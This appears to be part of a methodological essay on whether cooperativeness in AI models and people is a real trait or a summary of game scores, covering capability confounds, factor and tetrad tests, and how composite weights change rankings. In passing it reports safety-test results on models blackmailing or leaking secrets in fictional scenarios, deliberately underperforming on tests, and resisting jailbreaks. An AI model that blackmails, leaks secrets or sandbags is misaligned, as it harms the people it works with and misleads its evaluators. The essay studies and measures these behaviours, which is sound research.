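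Some of the 37 behaviors are near duplicates, which could have strengthened the first component. "Deception" and "strategic deception" correlate at 0.93, and the list includes both privacy and privacy protection. The weakest positive loadings belong mostly to behaviors on which nearly every model did well, such as not deliberately underperforming on tests (average score 4.83, loading 0.23). Scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores, so these low loadings don't show that the behaviors are separate dispositions.

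The use of a single judge is a more serious concern. If Claude Opus 4.5 prefers a certain style, such as careful, well-organized answers, models that write in that style will score higher on all 37 behaviors. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's scores with human ratings on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84 with the average rating. On about 450 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.77 with those of a judge from OpenAI and at 0.72 with those of a judge from Google. All three judges rated Claude models higher than others by similar amounts, which is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't favoring Claude models.

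However, these checks can't rule out a preference that all the judges share. Humans and the judge also often disagreed about which faults made an answer bad, with agreement of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more informative check would be to have one judge score half of the behaviors and a human panel score the other half. If correlations between the two halves were much weaker than those within each half, part of the general component would come from the judging.

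Developers are another possible common cause. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores, whereas differences between random groups of the same sizes would account for about 35%. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the correlations could come from developers training for many of these behaviors at once. A company that invests heavily in safety training may improve honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation separately, without giving the model a single disposition that connects them.

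### Holding capability constant

Petrova and Burden also compared the general component with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests into one number. Among the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so capability can predict about half the variance in the component (0.72² = 52%).

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among models of equal capability. If the scores correlate with each other at r₁₂ and with capability at r₁ and r₂, the partial correlation is

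(r₁₂ − r₁ × r₂) ÷ √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²)).

The numerator of this fraction subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce from the observed correlation. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variance that remains in each score after accounting for capability.

Petrova and Burden don't report partial correlations between behaviors, but their averages allow an illustration. A component with 60.2% of the variance implies a typical loading of √0.602 = 0.78. If capability affects behavior only through the general component, a typical behavior correlates with capability at 0.72 × 0.78 = 0.56. Capability alone would then make two behaviors correlate at 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31, and the average correlation of 0.54 would fall to

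(0.54 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 0.33.

So capability could account for more than half of the average correlation and still leave a substantial relation. If every partial correlation were 0.33, the first component would account for about 35% of the remaining variance, compared with a random-data threshold of about 14% in Petrova and Burden's parallel analysis.

These figures are rough because the correlation of 0.72 comes from only 19 models. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the partial correlation could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.13. The index is also an imperfect measure of the abilities that matter in these scenarios, so adjusting for it removes only part of capability's effect, and the rest can be mistaken for a disposition. If the index's reliability for that purpose were 0.8, the true correlation with capability would be about 0.80 and the partial correlation about 0.24.

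### Larger samples and less agreement

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a different conclusion about safety tests. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. The probability that a model passes a question, which here means giving the safe or truthful answer, is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question distinguishes between models above and below that difficulty. The researchers estimated a separate θ for each of eight tests, then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities in 134 models.

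A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fit badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors accounted for 77%. Two factors were enough by some criteria and three were needed by others, but one was too few by all of them.

| Factor | Tests | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless requests that look harmful), in reverse | Language models |
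| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods); Do-Not-Answer (refusing harmful requests) | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (refusing harmful requests); Health-ORSC (handling risky health questions) | Searching for set phrases |

This study did not measure capability, but its correlations are still informative. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer at 0.52. If capability alone produced both correlations, typical loadings on it would be 0.94 for the first pair and 0.72 for the second, and tests from different pairs would correlate at about 0.68. Instead, the refusal and truthfulness factors correlate at 0.01. Capability may strongly influence one of these factors, but it can't be the only cause of both.

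Some of the factor structure may be method variance, meaning that it reflects how the tests are scored rather than what they measure. The last column of the table shows that the tests group by scoring method as neatly as by subject. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests but groups with truthfulness, and the two tests in the last row are the only ones that rely on set phrases.

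Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviors do not include excessive refusal, which may be one reason they found a single component. In the eight-test study, OR-Bench-Hard, which measures excessive refusal, correlates at −0.67 to −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because a model that refuses everything fails the first test and passes the other two. A battery of games needs a similar test in which indiscriminate cooperation scores badly.

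Wang and colleagues measured capability directly, by combining scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They compared it with two kinds of safe behavior: not blackmailing anyone or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests when the user tries standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Among the first 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and at 0.08 with refusing harmful requests. After they added about 20 more models, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34.

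The negative relation weakened and the positive one strengthened, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two other safety tests disappeared, with the correlation going from −0.64 among seven models to 0.02 among 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

Correlations with capability within each developer's models vary even more.

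| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | 0.26 |

No single row is strong evidence, since four models would fall into a perfectly reversed order by chance one time in 24. But the averages are close to zero, and we would expect them to be positive if greater capability reliably made models safer. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, safety and capability increased together, perhaps because these companies improved their safety training as they built stronger models.

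### Confounder or part of cooperation

Whether researchers should hold capability constant depends on how it affects the scores. If it does so through reading the rules, following the format or remembering the game from a textbook, it is a confounder, an outside cause that makes two measures correlate even when the things they are meant to measure are unconnected. Researchers studying willingness to help should then remove its effect. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference in reading comprehension for a difference in cooperative disposition.

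But cooperation may itself depend partly on capability. Helping someone requires working out what would help, and contributing for the group's benefit requires recognizing that contributing raises the group's total. If more capable models cooperate more because they can predict these consequences, holding capability constant removes part of the cooperativeness the researcher set out to measure.

Suppose that each score is 0.5 × capability + 0.5 × willingness + noise, where capability and willingness are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and the noise brings the variance of the scores to 1. Scores on two games then correlate at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Holding capability constant lowers the correlation to 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. The 0.50 figure is the better guide to how consistently models will behave across games, and the 0.33 figure is the better guide to how consistently willing they are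 to cooperate. A study that reports only one of them leaves out information that readers may need.

Statistics can't determine which description of capability is right, because both imply the same correlations. Adjusting for capability can also mislead even when capability doesn't influence how a model behaves. If wealthy developers build more capable models and also spend more on safety training, capability partly reflects the developer's budget, and holding it constant would remove some of the effect of that training.

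### Designs that separate ability from willingness

Comprehension checks deal with the simplest confounder, which is that some models misunderstand the payoffs. Researchers can ask each model what every player would earn under several combinations of choices, then test whether cooperation still correlates across games among the models that answer correctly. They should ask these questions in a separate conversation, since working through the payoffs could change how a model plays. The debate about confusion among human players suggests that passing one quiz is not enough, so the checks should use several differently worded questions.

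Comparing models of similar capability avoids the assumption that capability has linear effects. In Wang and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same capability score but avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions. Differences this large can't come from the measured capability. They could still come from abilities that knowledge tests miss, such as planning, so researchers should match models on more than one kind of test.

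Researchers can disguise famous games to test whether the correlations between games depend on players recognizing them. For example, a prisoner's dilemma can be presented as two farmers deciding whether to maintain a shared irrigation channel, with the same payoffs but without the name or the usual story about suspects. If recognition causes the correlations, disguising every game should weaken them. But a longer story is harder to understand, which could increase the influence of reading ability, so disguised games also need comprehension checks.

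Researchers can also change the payoffs so that understanding and habitual cooperation lead to different choices. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, each token contributed pays each of the four players 0.4. If it paid only 0.2, the contributor would lose 0.8 and the other three would gain 0.6 in total, so a model that values the others' tokens no more than its own would have no reason to contribute. A model that still contributes as much as before probably misunderstands the game or picks whatever looks cooperative, and its high scores elsewhere are weaker evidence of willingness to help.

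All of these comparisons need more models than most studies have included. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.33 with 80% probability takes about 70 independent models, and models from the same developer are not independent. Wang and colleagues had results on all three of their main safety tests for 18 models, and they calculate that this sample could reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more.

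## Whether cooperativeness causes the scores or summarises them

Suppose a researcher tests enough AI models, holds capability constant, and finds that cooperation scores still correlate across games. She could conclude that cooperativeness is a property of the models that causes the scores, or she could use the word as shorthand for the scores taken together. Researchers who study people have the same choice. If cooperativeness is a cause, it should also affect play in games that nobody has tried yet, whereas a summary describes only the games that went into it.

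### Thermometers and price indexes

Several thermometers in one room give similar readings because the temperature of the room affects them all. Psychologists call such measures reflective, because they reflect something that exists before anyone measures it. The reflective model uses the equation of the one-factor model,

xᵢ = λᵢ × F + eᵢ,

and adds a claim about causes, which is that F (the temperature, or a person's cooperativeness) produces the scores. According to *Formative and Reflective Models*, changing the cause should change the indicators, meaning the scores that measure it, but changing one indicator directly should leave the cause alone. Heating the room raises every reading, while a warm hand on one thermometer raises only that reading.

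A cost-of-living index works the other way round. Statisticians multiply the prices of rent, bread, fuel and other goods by weights and add them up:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

When bread gets more expensive, a consumer price index rises because bread is part of it, but the index didn't make bread more expensive. This is a formative model, in which the scores make up the construct (the thing the researcher wants to measure).

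The word "formative" covers two models that Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, take care to separate. In a composite, such as the index, the construct is exactly the weighted sum, and the weights are a matter of convenience. In a causal-indicator model, the scores are causes of something that they don't fully determine:

F = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ.

Bollen and Bauldry give exposure to stress as an example. Losing a job, getting divorced and moving house each add to it. Each event's effect is a γ (gamma), and ζ (zeta) stands for all other sources of stress.

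Reflective indicators with positive loadings must correlate positively, because the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Formative indicators, such as the prices in a price index, need not correlate at all. The index is still valid if rents rise while fuel gets cheaper.

Reflective indicators are also interchangeable. If one of five thermometers breaks, the other four still measure the room's temperature, only a little less precisely. Removing rent from a cost-of-living index, by contrast, changes what the index measures.

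Finally, reflective indicators are unrelated once F is fixed, a property called local independence. When the room is at exactly 20 degrees, only the errors vary, so a high reading on one thermometer doesn't help predict the others. Fixing a composite, by contrast, usually makes its components negatively correlated. If the index stays the same while rent goes up, something else must have become cheaper. With four unrelated scores of equal variance and equal weight, any two correlate at −0.33 among people who have the same total.

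### The tetrad test

Nobody can observe F and hold it fixed, but the reflective model also restricts the correlations between scores. With four indicators of one factor, there are three ways to divide them into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives λ₁ × λ₂ × λ₃ × λ₄, so

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃.

Take loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
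|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.56 and 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.48 and 0.35 | 0.168 |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.168 |

The difference between two of these products is a tetrad, and a one-factor model implies that every tetrad is zero. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, used this condition to develop a significance test that distinguishes reflective indicators from causal ones. The causal-indicator model doesn't restrict the tetrads of four causal indicators, because it doesn't restrict the correlations between them.

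Bollen and Bauldry applied the test to five survey answers from 483 Americans. In two, people rated their health and their satisfaction with it. The other three recorded whether they had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, and whether they had been hospitalized or disabled in that year and, separately, in the four years before it. The two ratings correlated at 0.56, but the two hospital questions correlated at −0.23. A model with all five answers as reflective indicators of perceived health failed the test (a chi-square of 38.76 with 5 degrees of freedom). A model in which the three events influence perceived health, which in turn influences the two ratings, passed (1.66 with 2 degrees of freedom). The second model is plausible because a hospital stay is more likely to lower someone's opinion of her health than to result from it. Bollen and Bauldry add that other models might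 fit equally well.

The Norwegian panel's four games, which were compatible with one factor in the earlier check, also pass this test. Their products are 0.026, 0.012 and 0.033, and sampling error could easily produce differences of this size. But the test is weak here because the correlations are so small that they keep all the products close to zero.

Passing would not prove a common cause, even in a huge sample. Four unrelated scores pass because every product is zero. Thomson's overlapping processes also pass if there are enough of them, as do tendencies that reinforce one another equally. In *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, Edwards (2011) notes that formative indicators could show the reflective pattern by chance. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) adds that a shared method of measurement can produce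 similar correlations.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a common cause either. Suppose the first two games in the table have similar instructions, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. The first product becomes 0.198 and the test fails, although F affects all four games as before. The tetrad test can therefore reject a model in which F is the only source of the correlations, but it can't show whether F exists.

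### What a reflective model commits its user to

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that a researcher can't consistently fit a one-factor model to a battery of games and say that she believes only in a useful equation, not in a cooperative disposition. Their argument has three main parts.

The researcher wrote the scores as functions of cooperativeness, F, but could have written F as a function of the scores. The natural reason for the researcher's choice is that people differ in cooperativeness before they play.

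The second part concerns error. She will want to say that a player's score may be too high or too low, perhaps because he misread the instructions. But a score can be wrong in this way only if there is a fact about how cooperative he is. Researchers make the same assumption when they correct for noise, because they are estimating how strongly two tendencies would correlate if they could measure them perfectly.

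The third part concerns different tests of the same trait. If cooperativeness is only the scores in a particular set of games, then a dictator game and a trust game together measure one thing, and a trust game and a public goods game together measure another. It would then make no sense to say that all three games measure one trait, as they do in a one-factor model.

This argument shows what someone who uses a reflective model has to believe to be consistent, not that the belief is true. Borsboom and colleagues stress that a good fit doesn't establish that a latent variable exists. They cite Wood (1978), who treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions and found that a standard latent-variable model fit the results perfectly.

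Some philosophers think that even the claim about consistency is too strong. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, describes a reply by Hood (2013), who argued that choosing a reflective model doesn't necessarily require believing that the trait exists. That seems right for a researcher who only wants a compact description of her data. But she then can't explain people's choices by their cooperativeness, as in "he contributed because he is a cooperative person", and such explanations are the main attraction of the cooperative phenotype.

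Even a researcher who believes in the trait can't conclude from a factor model alone that it does anything inside one person. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the model supports only a causal claim about differences between people: if two groups differ in the trait, their average scores will differ as a result. They illustrate this with an imagined account of Einstein completing a number series. He sees the problem, recalls how addition works, tries some rules and suddenly has an insight, and general intelligence doesn't appear as a separate cause at any step. Likewise, the dictator in a dictator game may read the rules, picture the recipient, decide that half looks fair and type "5", without a step at which cooperativeness acts.

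Two equally cooperative people may also give for different reasons, one out of sympathy and the other out of habit. The comparison with thermometers fails here, because the same physical process moves a thermometer's reading each time. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person had their own factor structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two factors still fit the differences between people very well. A single cooperation factor can therefore fit a sample even if most people in the population have several separate motives.

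### The dispute over formative measurement

Researchers who don't want to claim a common cause can instead use a formative model, in which the scores determine the construct. Interest in these models grew after Bollen and Lennox (1991) pointed out that such scores need not correlate, and that leaving one out removes part of the construct. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) quote Bollen and Lennox's warning that without external criteria, such a construct is "psychologically uninterpretable".

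Edwards thinks formative measurement should be abandoned, partly because a construct made from unlike parts has no clear meaning. He compares such a construct to a survey question that people must answer with a single rating of three different things. A cooperativeness score that adds gifts to punishment has this problem, because a player who gives half and never punishes can get the same total as one who gives nothing and punishes every free rider.

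He also objects that the meaning depends on what the researcher wants to predict. She can't estimate the effects of causal indicators on F from those indicators alone, however many she has. She has to add at least two measures of F's consequences, and the estimates change with the consequences she picks. Kumar and colleagues' results for teams of AI agents show how serious this can be. Contributing to the public good would raise a model's score if the researcher wanted to predict the quality of the teams' reports but lower it if she wanted to predict their completeness, and both scores would be called "cooperativeness".

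Edwards also objects that formative models assume each score is free of error, which is plainly false for single choices in games. He further argues that if giving is part of cooperativeness, it can't also cause cooperativeness, because a part doesn't cause the whole that contains it. He recommends reflective models for the separate parts. For cooperation research, that would mean measuring generosity with several giving games and punishment with several punishment games, without combining them into one construct.

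Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, reply that critics often confuse causal indicators with composites, and treat problems that affect all indicators as specific to causal ones. The distinction between causal indicators and composites answers the objection about parts and wholes. Divorce can cause stress because it isn't part of stress in the way that bread is part of the price index.

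The distinction also changes how to interpret unstable weights. Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, attributes the instability to incorrect models. If several scores cause one latent variable, their effects on it should be the same whichever consequence the researcher uses, apart from sampling error and changes of scale. On this view, the reversal in Kumar and colleagues' results would be evidence that the six games don't affect report writing through a single variable. The commentary *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators* (2017) accepts that reflective indicators can have unstable meanings too.

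Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that many different things have the same causes, so a list of causes can't single out one latent variable as the thing being measured. Divorce and job loss may cause stress, but also poverty and loneliness. Only effects, such as answers to questions about feeling stressed, can show which of these the researcher has measured. They would therefore stop using the word "measurement" for the part of a model that links causes to a latent variable.

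Most of this dispute doesn't matter for games, because game scores are unlikely to be causal indicators. Giving three euros to a stranger in a laboratory doesn't make someone a cooperative person, except perhaps through habits that build up over years. The realistic alternative to a reflective model is a composite, which both sides agree doesn't exist apart from the scores in it. Researchers can defend a composite as useful, but they can't use it to explain why anyone cooperated.

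### Scores that affect one another

Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list other possible relations between scores and constructs. In one, the things researchers observe are directly related parts of a causal system. Network models are based on this idea, and in them "cooperativeness" would name a cluster of tendencies that influence one another, as in the account of mutual reinforcement described earlier. The cluster is real, but it is neither a common cause nor a sum defined by researchers.

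Whether a network looks like a single factor depends on its links. Suppose four tendencies form a chain, so that generosity affects trust, trust affects willingness to join groups, and joining groups affects contributions. If neighbors in the chain correlate at 0.5, tendencies two steps apart correlate at 0.25 and the two ends at 0.125. The three tetrad products are then 0.25, 0.06 and 0.06, so the chain fails the test. A network in which every tendency affects every other equally would pass.

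As suggested earlier, researchers could reward people for contributing to a public good and then measure their gifts. This would help to distinguish a network from a common cause. If the network is a chain, the tendencies closest to contributing should change first. If cooperativeness is a composite, the rewards would raise the total, because contributions are part of it, but would not change gifts.

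These models can also be combined. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that data on psychological and social constructs will often violate the implications of both reflective and formative models.

### Which behaviors could be effects of cooperativeness

To decide how to treat an indicator, Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining that the construct changes and asking whether the indicator should change as a result. The next table applies this test to cooperativeness, understood as a willingness to give something up to benefit others.

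| Behavior | Would a greater willingness to benefit others increase it? | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Yes | Reflective |
| Trustee's return | Yes | Reflective |
| Contribution to a public good, played once | Yes, if the player understands the payoffs | Reflective |
| Trustor's transfer | Yes, but expectations matter as well | Partly reflective |
| Ultimatum proposer's offer | Yes, but so would fear of rejection | Partly reflective |
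| Joining a stag hunt | Only slightly if the player already expects the others to join | Weakly reflective |
| Punishing as an observer | Unclear, because it harms one person and may protect others | Mostly by definition |
| Rejecting a low offer | No, because it leaves both players with less | Only by definition |

The earlier evidence from people agrees fairly well with the table. People who give more also tend to return and contribute more, and rejecting low offers is almost unrelated to generosity. Punishment by observers is unclear in both the data and the table.

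Researchers can still include punishment in a cooperativeness score if they define cooperativeness as whatever helps a group to cooperate. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this kind of decision "measurement by fiat" and compares it to professional accreditation, where an authority decides which criteria count. This is honest as long as the researchers make the decision openly and before they see the correlations. Edwards warns against concluding that indicators are formative merely because they correlate weakly, since they may be poor reflective indicators. So researchers who set out to measure a single trait and find that their games are unrelated can't justify the score by calling it a composite afterwards.

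### Construct validity in AI models

Cooperativeness may need a different measurement model for AI models than for people. Kruasom argues that a construct's name is never enough to determine the right measurement model, because the choice also depends on how researchers define the construct, what they use it for and what role each indicator plays.

In their review of psychological testing in AI, Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern of responses. They make no claim about an underlying psychological state, which avoids attributing feelings or motives to software. But they also recommend factor analysis as a way to establish construct validity, which is to show that a score measures what it is meant to measure. If Borsboom and colleagues are right, a factor model assumes not only a pattern of responses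 but also something that exists before the responses and produces them.

If cooperativeness causes a model's scores, the cause could be a general rule for valuing others' payoffs, stored in the parameters that training fixes before any game begins. It need not be a feeling or a conscious motive. Whether such a rule exists probably depends on how the developer trained the model. A model trained to follow a broad principle might apply it in every game, and its scores would then be reflective, meaning that they share an underlying cause. If the developer instead trained honesty, fair division and helpfulness separately, a total score would be closer to a checklist.

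Even a checklist could produce a strong factor in a sample of models, because some developers may invest more in every item than others do. The scores might then pass the tetrad test too. The common cause would be real, but it would be the developers' effort, not a property of any single model. Borsboom and colleagues describe a gap between explaining differences among people and explaining an individual's behavior. That gap may therefore be even wider for AI models.

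The same caution applies to the broad component that Petrova and Burden found in 37 behaviors. Edwards groups principal component analysis with formative measurement because it combines scores into a weighted sum. The component therefore summarizes the behaviors but doesn't show what causes them.

Sensitivity to prompts is another obstacle, and Ye and colleagues note that it strains the assumption that traits are stable. When Han and colleagues changed only the units of the payoffs, Grok went from the least to the most cooperative of five models. In a reflective measurement model, one could treat this change as error, but an error that large leaves little reason to think any one version of the game measures an AI model's true level of cooperativeness. Whatever causes the scores may be a property of the AI model and the prompt together.

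AI models have an advantage over people as subjects because researchers can at least try to adjust a model's cooperativeness, using the further training and the changes to internal activity described earlier. Borsboom and colleagues show why this is hard with people by contrasting intelligence with height. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as being taller would, but nobody knows how to make a similar adjustment to his intelligence.

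One such internal change had opposite effects in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but a stag hunt is a weak indicator of willingness to benefit others. A fairer test would measure how a change affects dictators' gifts, trustees' returns and one-shot contributions to a public good in the same AI model. If a single change raised all three roughly in proportion to their loadings, and across differently worded prompts, that would be much stronger evidence for a reflective model than correlations between AI models.

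## What a single cooperativeness score can report

Companies have to choose between AI agents before researchers settle whether cooperativeness causes the scores or only summarizes them. So whoever publishes the scores has to decide now whether to report one number for each agent, several, or both.

Suppose two agents, A and B, have taken tests of three behaviors. Giving is how often an agent shares with a player who can't return the favor. Conditional cooperation is how often it cooperates with a partner who has just cooperated. Restraint from spite is how often it declines to give up its own points to destroy those of a player who has done nothing to it.

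| Agent | Giving | Conditional cooperation | Restraint from spite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Agent A is generous to strangers but fails to repay more than half of the partners who cooperate with it. Agent B nearly always repays cooperation, but it harms someone for no reason in 30% of the cases where it can. Their average scores are similar, so a buyer who sees only those would think the agents interchangeable.

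### How weights decide the ranking

The tie depends on counting the three behaviors equally. Doubling the weight on giving puts A ahead, 0.725 to 0.65. Doubling it on conditional cooperation puts B ahead, 0.75 to 0.625. For any weights that add up to 1, A's lead over B is

0.3 × (weight on giving) − 0.5 × (weight on conditional cooperation) + 0.2 × (weight on restraint).

If every possible set of weights were equally likely, A would win 55% of the time and B 45%.

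The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are a judgement too. Weighting games equally can also weight behaviors unequally. If a battery has two giving games and one game for each of two other behaviors, a plain average over the four games counts giving twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem in AI leaderboards and proposes smaller weights for tests with similar descriptions. However, the OECD warns against treating every high correlation as double counting. Across countries, the share of firms that use the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that have a website, but the two may still be different things that both deserve to count.

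Rescaling the scores also changes their weights. Publishers often stretch each score so that the lowest agent gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Suppose giving and conditional cooperation already range from 0 to 1 among the agents tested, but restraint ranges only from 0.5 to 1. Stretching changes A's restraint from 0.9 to 0.8 and B's from 0.7 to 0.4, so A now leads by 0.67 to 0.60, although the weights are nominally equal. If the publisher then adds an agent with a restraint score of 0, stretching no longer changes the restraint scores, and A and B tie again even though neither agent has changed.

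Real leaderboards are sensitive to such choices. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six tests of language models' capability. The top model changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, in 19% when they varied moderately, and in 63% when they varied a great deal. Dropping a test that nearly duplicated another moved the leader to fourth place, even though the rankings with and without it ordered about 97% of pairs of models the same way. With well over a thousand models, those at the top are probably almost tied, so a leader is easier to dislodge than it would be among 25. But weights matter most when tests rank models differently, and cooperation games correlate much less strongly with one another than capability tests do.

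### Whether punishment should count for or against

Before choosing a weight for punishment, the publisher of a cooperativeness score has to decide whether punishment should count at all, and if so, whether it should raise or lower the score. Li and Shirado describe costly punishment as crucial for enforcing cooperative norms in human societies, which is a reason to let it raise the score, but it also harms somebody, which is a reason to let it lower the score. There is also a case for leaving punishment out, since it forms a separate factor in people.

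In the same study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated about equally in the three cooperation games, but GPT-4o punished a partner who had treated it badly in 13% of trials and Gemini did so in 100%. The models' overall scores therefore depend heavily on whether punishment counts as cooperative. The table averages each model's three cooperation percentages with its percentage for punishing or, in the last row, for not punishing.

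| Second-party punishment | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80 | 81 |
| Raises the score | 64 | 86 |
| Lowers the score | 82 | 61 |

Gemini scores as either far more or far less cooperative than GPT-4o, depending on whether the measure counts positively or negatively toward cooperativeness. If the score used third-party punishment instead, the two models would be within about a point of each other either way, because both chose to punish in nearly every trial.

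The argument for a positive sign also assumes that punishment makes others cooperate, which may not be true among AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with people in a public goods game. Once players could punish, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while the agents' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Agents that contributed more also attracted more punishment, although this result changed direction between model sizes and varied considerably with the prompt's wording.

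It is safest to leave punishment out of the total and report it separately for free riders, cooperators, and players who have done nothing. Harming players who have done nothing should clearly lower the score, but it is less clear whether punishing the other two groups should raise or lower it. Someone who wants to reward norm enforcement could still add the punishment of free riders, but should first show that such punishment raises contributions among the agents being scored.

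### Whether generosity can make up for spite

A third agent, C, always gives, always repays cooperation, and destroys an innocent player's points in 90% of its opportunities. Its scores are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, so its average is also 0.70. Other ways of combining the scores penalize a low score more than the average does. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores' product, the harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, and the minimum is the lowest score.

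| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

An arithmetic mean lets a surplus in one behavior offset an equal deficit in another, however high or low the scores are. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023) calls this perfect substitutability and describes substitutability under a geometric mean as partial. A geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so if C doubled its restraint from 0.1 to 0.2, it could halve its giving from 1.0 to 0.5 and keep the same overall score. The geometric mean therefore rewards an agent most for improving its worst behavior, but generosity can still offset some spite. It also requires positive scores with a meaningful zero, so a publisher can't use it on standardized scores, about half of which are negative.

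Arithmetic means are also easier to manipulate. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), they are the default in many well-known collections of AI tests. A developer whose model trails the leader can catch up by training it on some of the tests until the gains add up to the deficit times the total number of tests. In a battery of six games, a model 0.05 behind needs a total gain of 0.30, which it could get by learning to split the money equally in a single dictator game. Under the minimum rule, that training would not raise the model's overall score unless giving was its lowest score.

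A harmonic mean gives low scores more weight, so a few of them, and any noise in them, can dominate the result. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that in a coding test scored by a harmonic mean over 498 tasks, 10 tasks can account for more than half of the weight. If C's restraint score came from ten trials, one more of those trials without spite would raise its harmonic mean from 0.25 to 0.43, but its arithmetic mean only from 0.70 to 0.73.

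The choice of mean sometimes makes little difference. *ATLAS* (2026) combines three scores for each of 26 language models, and the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means gave almost identical rankings (rank correlations of at least 0.995). That can happen when few models have profiles as lopsided as C's. Lopsided profiles should be more common in cooperation games, because scores on different games correlate only weakly.

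A pass mark for one behavior prevents the others from compensating for a low score on it. If the publisher requires a restraint score of at least 0.8, A passes and B and C fail, however generous they are. This seems right for unprovoked harm, because the player whose points C destroys gets nothing from C's gifts to other people. But players who score 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite results, so a pass mark needs more trials than an average does. It may also let the remaining behaviors offset one another, which is easier to defend when all of them benefit somebody.

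### How much of a total is general

Even with agreed weights, a reliable total may not measure a single thing. Omega-hierarchical is the share of a total score's variance that comes from the general factor. Take six indicators in two groups of three, for example three giving games and three games of reciprocity. Suppose that each has a loading of 0.5 on a general factor and 0.5 on a factor for its own group, as in the bifactor model. Each indicator then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.50 = 1, of which 0.50 is noise. In the sum of all six, loadings on the same factor add up before squaring:

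- General factor: (6 × 0.5)² = 9
- Group factors: 2 × (3 × 0.5)² = 4.5
- Noise: 6 × 0.5 = 3

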